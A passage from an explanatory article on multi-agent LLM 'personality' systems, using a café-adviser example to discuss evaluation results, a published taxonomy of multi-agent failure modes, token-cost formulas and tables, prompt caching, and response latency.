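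The project's own evaluation found that this more elaborate design sometimes made its personas less distinct than a single handwritten prompt did. A reply to the developer's forum post quotes the results. The system passed 12 of 24 checks of whether its response fitted the event, and it did worst on jealousy, attempts to repair a relationship, and rejection. With so few checks, the 95% interval for the pass rate is wide, from about 31% to 69%.

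Most of the trouble seems to start in appraisal, the first step, which works out what the user's message means for the relationship before the competing pressures, desire and defence, respond. Suppose a jealous user writes, "You seem to get on very well with her." If appraisal misses the jealousy, desire and defence both react to a friendly remark. Even with excellent persona prompts, they are then responding to a situation in which their characters wouldn't behave differently. In scenes where someone wants more distance, appraisal sometimes confused who wanted it.

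The same thing could happen to the café adviser. If a first step summarised the request as "user wants encouragement for a new business", Candour would answer a question the user never asked, and the designer might waste days making Candour's prompt blunter. Sending every module the original request as well as the summary would avoid a shared misreading, and logging the summary would let the designer see where the meaning changed.

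According to the forum reply, the project's documents are also inconsistent about whether a normal run makes two model calls or five. People need to know which version produced the results, because the system's main attraction is that they can inspect it.

### Fourteen ways for agent teams to fail

Failures outside the modules are common in larger agent systems too. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 failure modes by reading 150 records of agents at work. The people who labelled the records agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). The paper's final version covers more than 1,600 records from seven systems, most of them labelled by a language model.

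The 14 modes fall into three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports the shares below from an earlier breakdown. The last column applies each group to the café adviser.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples | Possible case in the café adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | About 42% | Unclear roles, no rule for stopping | Care and Caution both suggest the market stall, and nobody checks the rent |
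| Misalignment between agents | About 37% | Lost information, conflicting assumptions | Candour assumes a signed lease, Care an unsigned one |
| Verification | About 21% | Stopping too early, wrong test for success | The judge accepts the arithmetic without checking it |

These figures can't predict how often a personality system will fail. Most of the agents divided programming or mathematics tasks among themselves, which requires many handovers, while Candour, Care and Caution all answer the same request. The agents also ran on old models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

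The researchers then tried to repair two of the systems with clearer role prompts and a different arrangement of the agents. The gains were modest, up to 15.6% for ChatDev, which simulates a software company, and the researchers considered such fixes insufficient. They think many failures come from the design of the whole system, which rewording one prompt can't change.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the classification doesn't let builders predict from a system's design which of the 14 failures it will have. They have to run the system and read its logs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification that allows several labels for one failure, because a failure often has more than one cause. The paper also warns that builders could use this kind of monitoring to make an unreliable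 system look trustworthy.

Before debugging a team, a builder should check whether one agent would do the job. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Budget-matched debates gave similar results. A fair test of the café adviser would therefore include one strong model with the same spreadsheet and rental listings, and Self-MoA running on that model.

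### The cost of n modules and r rounds

Suppose n modules each write a draft, revise it in r rounds of exchange, and pass everything to a judge that writes the reply. The system makes n(r + 1) + 1 model calls. To work out the cost, let c be the number of tokens every call reads before any drafts, including the instructions, the request and the earlier conversation, let y be the length of a draft, and let z be the length of the reply.

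The transcript grows with every round. Each module reads n drafts in the first round of exchange, 2n in the second and rn in the last. All n modules together therefore read n²y(1 + 2 + … + r) tokens of drafts, which equals n²yr(r + 1)/2. The judge reads all n(r + 1) drafts once. The totals are:

- Input tokens: I = c(n(r + 1) + 1) + n²yr(r + 1)/2 + n(r + 1)y
- Output tokens: O = n(r + 1)y + z
- Cost: aI + bO, where a is the price of an input token and b the price of an output token

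In the café example, there are three modules and one round of exchange, c is 2,000 tokens, and each draft and the reply are 400 tokens long. The instructions, request and conversation take up 7 × 2,000 = 14,000 input tokens across the seven calls. The modules also read 9 × 400 = 3,600 tokens of drafts, and the judge reads 6 × 400 = 2,400, which brings the input to 20,000 tokens. The output is six drafts and one reply, or 7 × 400 = 2,800 tokens.

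Sim lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Grok's multi-agent model. At those prices, the café reply costs 2.5 cents for input and 0.7 cents for output, or 3.2 cents in total. A single call would cost 0.35 cents. At 10,000 such messages a day, the daily bill would be $320 instead of $35.

| Set-up | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
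| One model | 1 | 2,000 | 400 | 0.35 cents |
| 3 modules, no exchange | 4 | 9,200 | 1,600 | 1.55 cents |
| 3 modules, one round | 7 | 20,000 | 2,800 | 3.20 cents |
| 3 modules, three rounds | 13 | 52,400 | 5,200 | 7.85 cents |
| 16 modules, one round | 33 | 181,200 | 13,200 | 25.95 cents |

Going from 3 modules to 16 multiplies the cost by about eight, more than the roughly fivefold increase in modules, because each module's input includes every other module's draft. With 16 modules, these drafts make up more than half of the input. Including only the previous round's drafts cuts the cost of the three-round debate by about a sixth, to 6.5 cents, but doesn't change the cost of a single round.

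The formula leaves out reasoning tokens, which models write before their visible answer and which xAI also bills. If each of the seven calls uses 2,000 of them, the cost of the café reply rises from 3.2 to 6.7 cents. Web searches and other tools cost extra.

Some repeated input can be cheaper. xAI charged $3.00 per million input tokens for Grok 4 but only $0.75 for cached input, which its servers had recently processed. Vendors usually give this discount only for text that matches an earlier prompt from the start. If each module's prompt begins with its own character description, the modules can't share a cached copy of the café plan. Putting the plan first and the character last could save money, but the designer should check that each module's output still reflects its character.

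### How long the user waits

Modules that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one. If the slowest draft in each round takes t seconds and the judge takes t_J, the reply is complete after

L = (r + 1)t + t_J.

With one round of exchange and five seconds for every call, the user waits at least ten seconds for the first word and 15 for the complete reply. If the three modules speak one at a time, the complete reply takes 35 seconds. A single model would start answering almost at once and finish in five seconds.

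Adding parallel modules also makes a slow round more likely. Suppose each module independently finishes within eight seconds 90% of the time. With three modules, all of them finish within eight seconds in 73% of rounds (0.9³). With 16 modules, this falls to 19% (0.9¹⁶).

A time limit prevents one slow module from holding up the reply, but it can also change the advice. fshiori's program gives each model 30 seconds by default and continues with two if the third fails, marking the decision as "degraded". This is a reasonable compromise for a council of similar models. But if the missing module is Candour, the café owner may get a quick, friendly answer without the one objection the designer built the system to raise. A personality system should record which module failed and retry a module like Candour on another model before replying.
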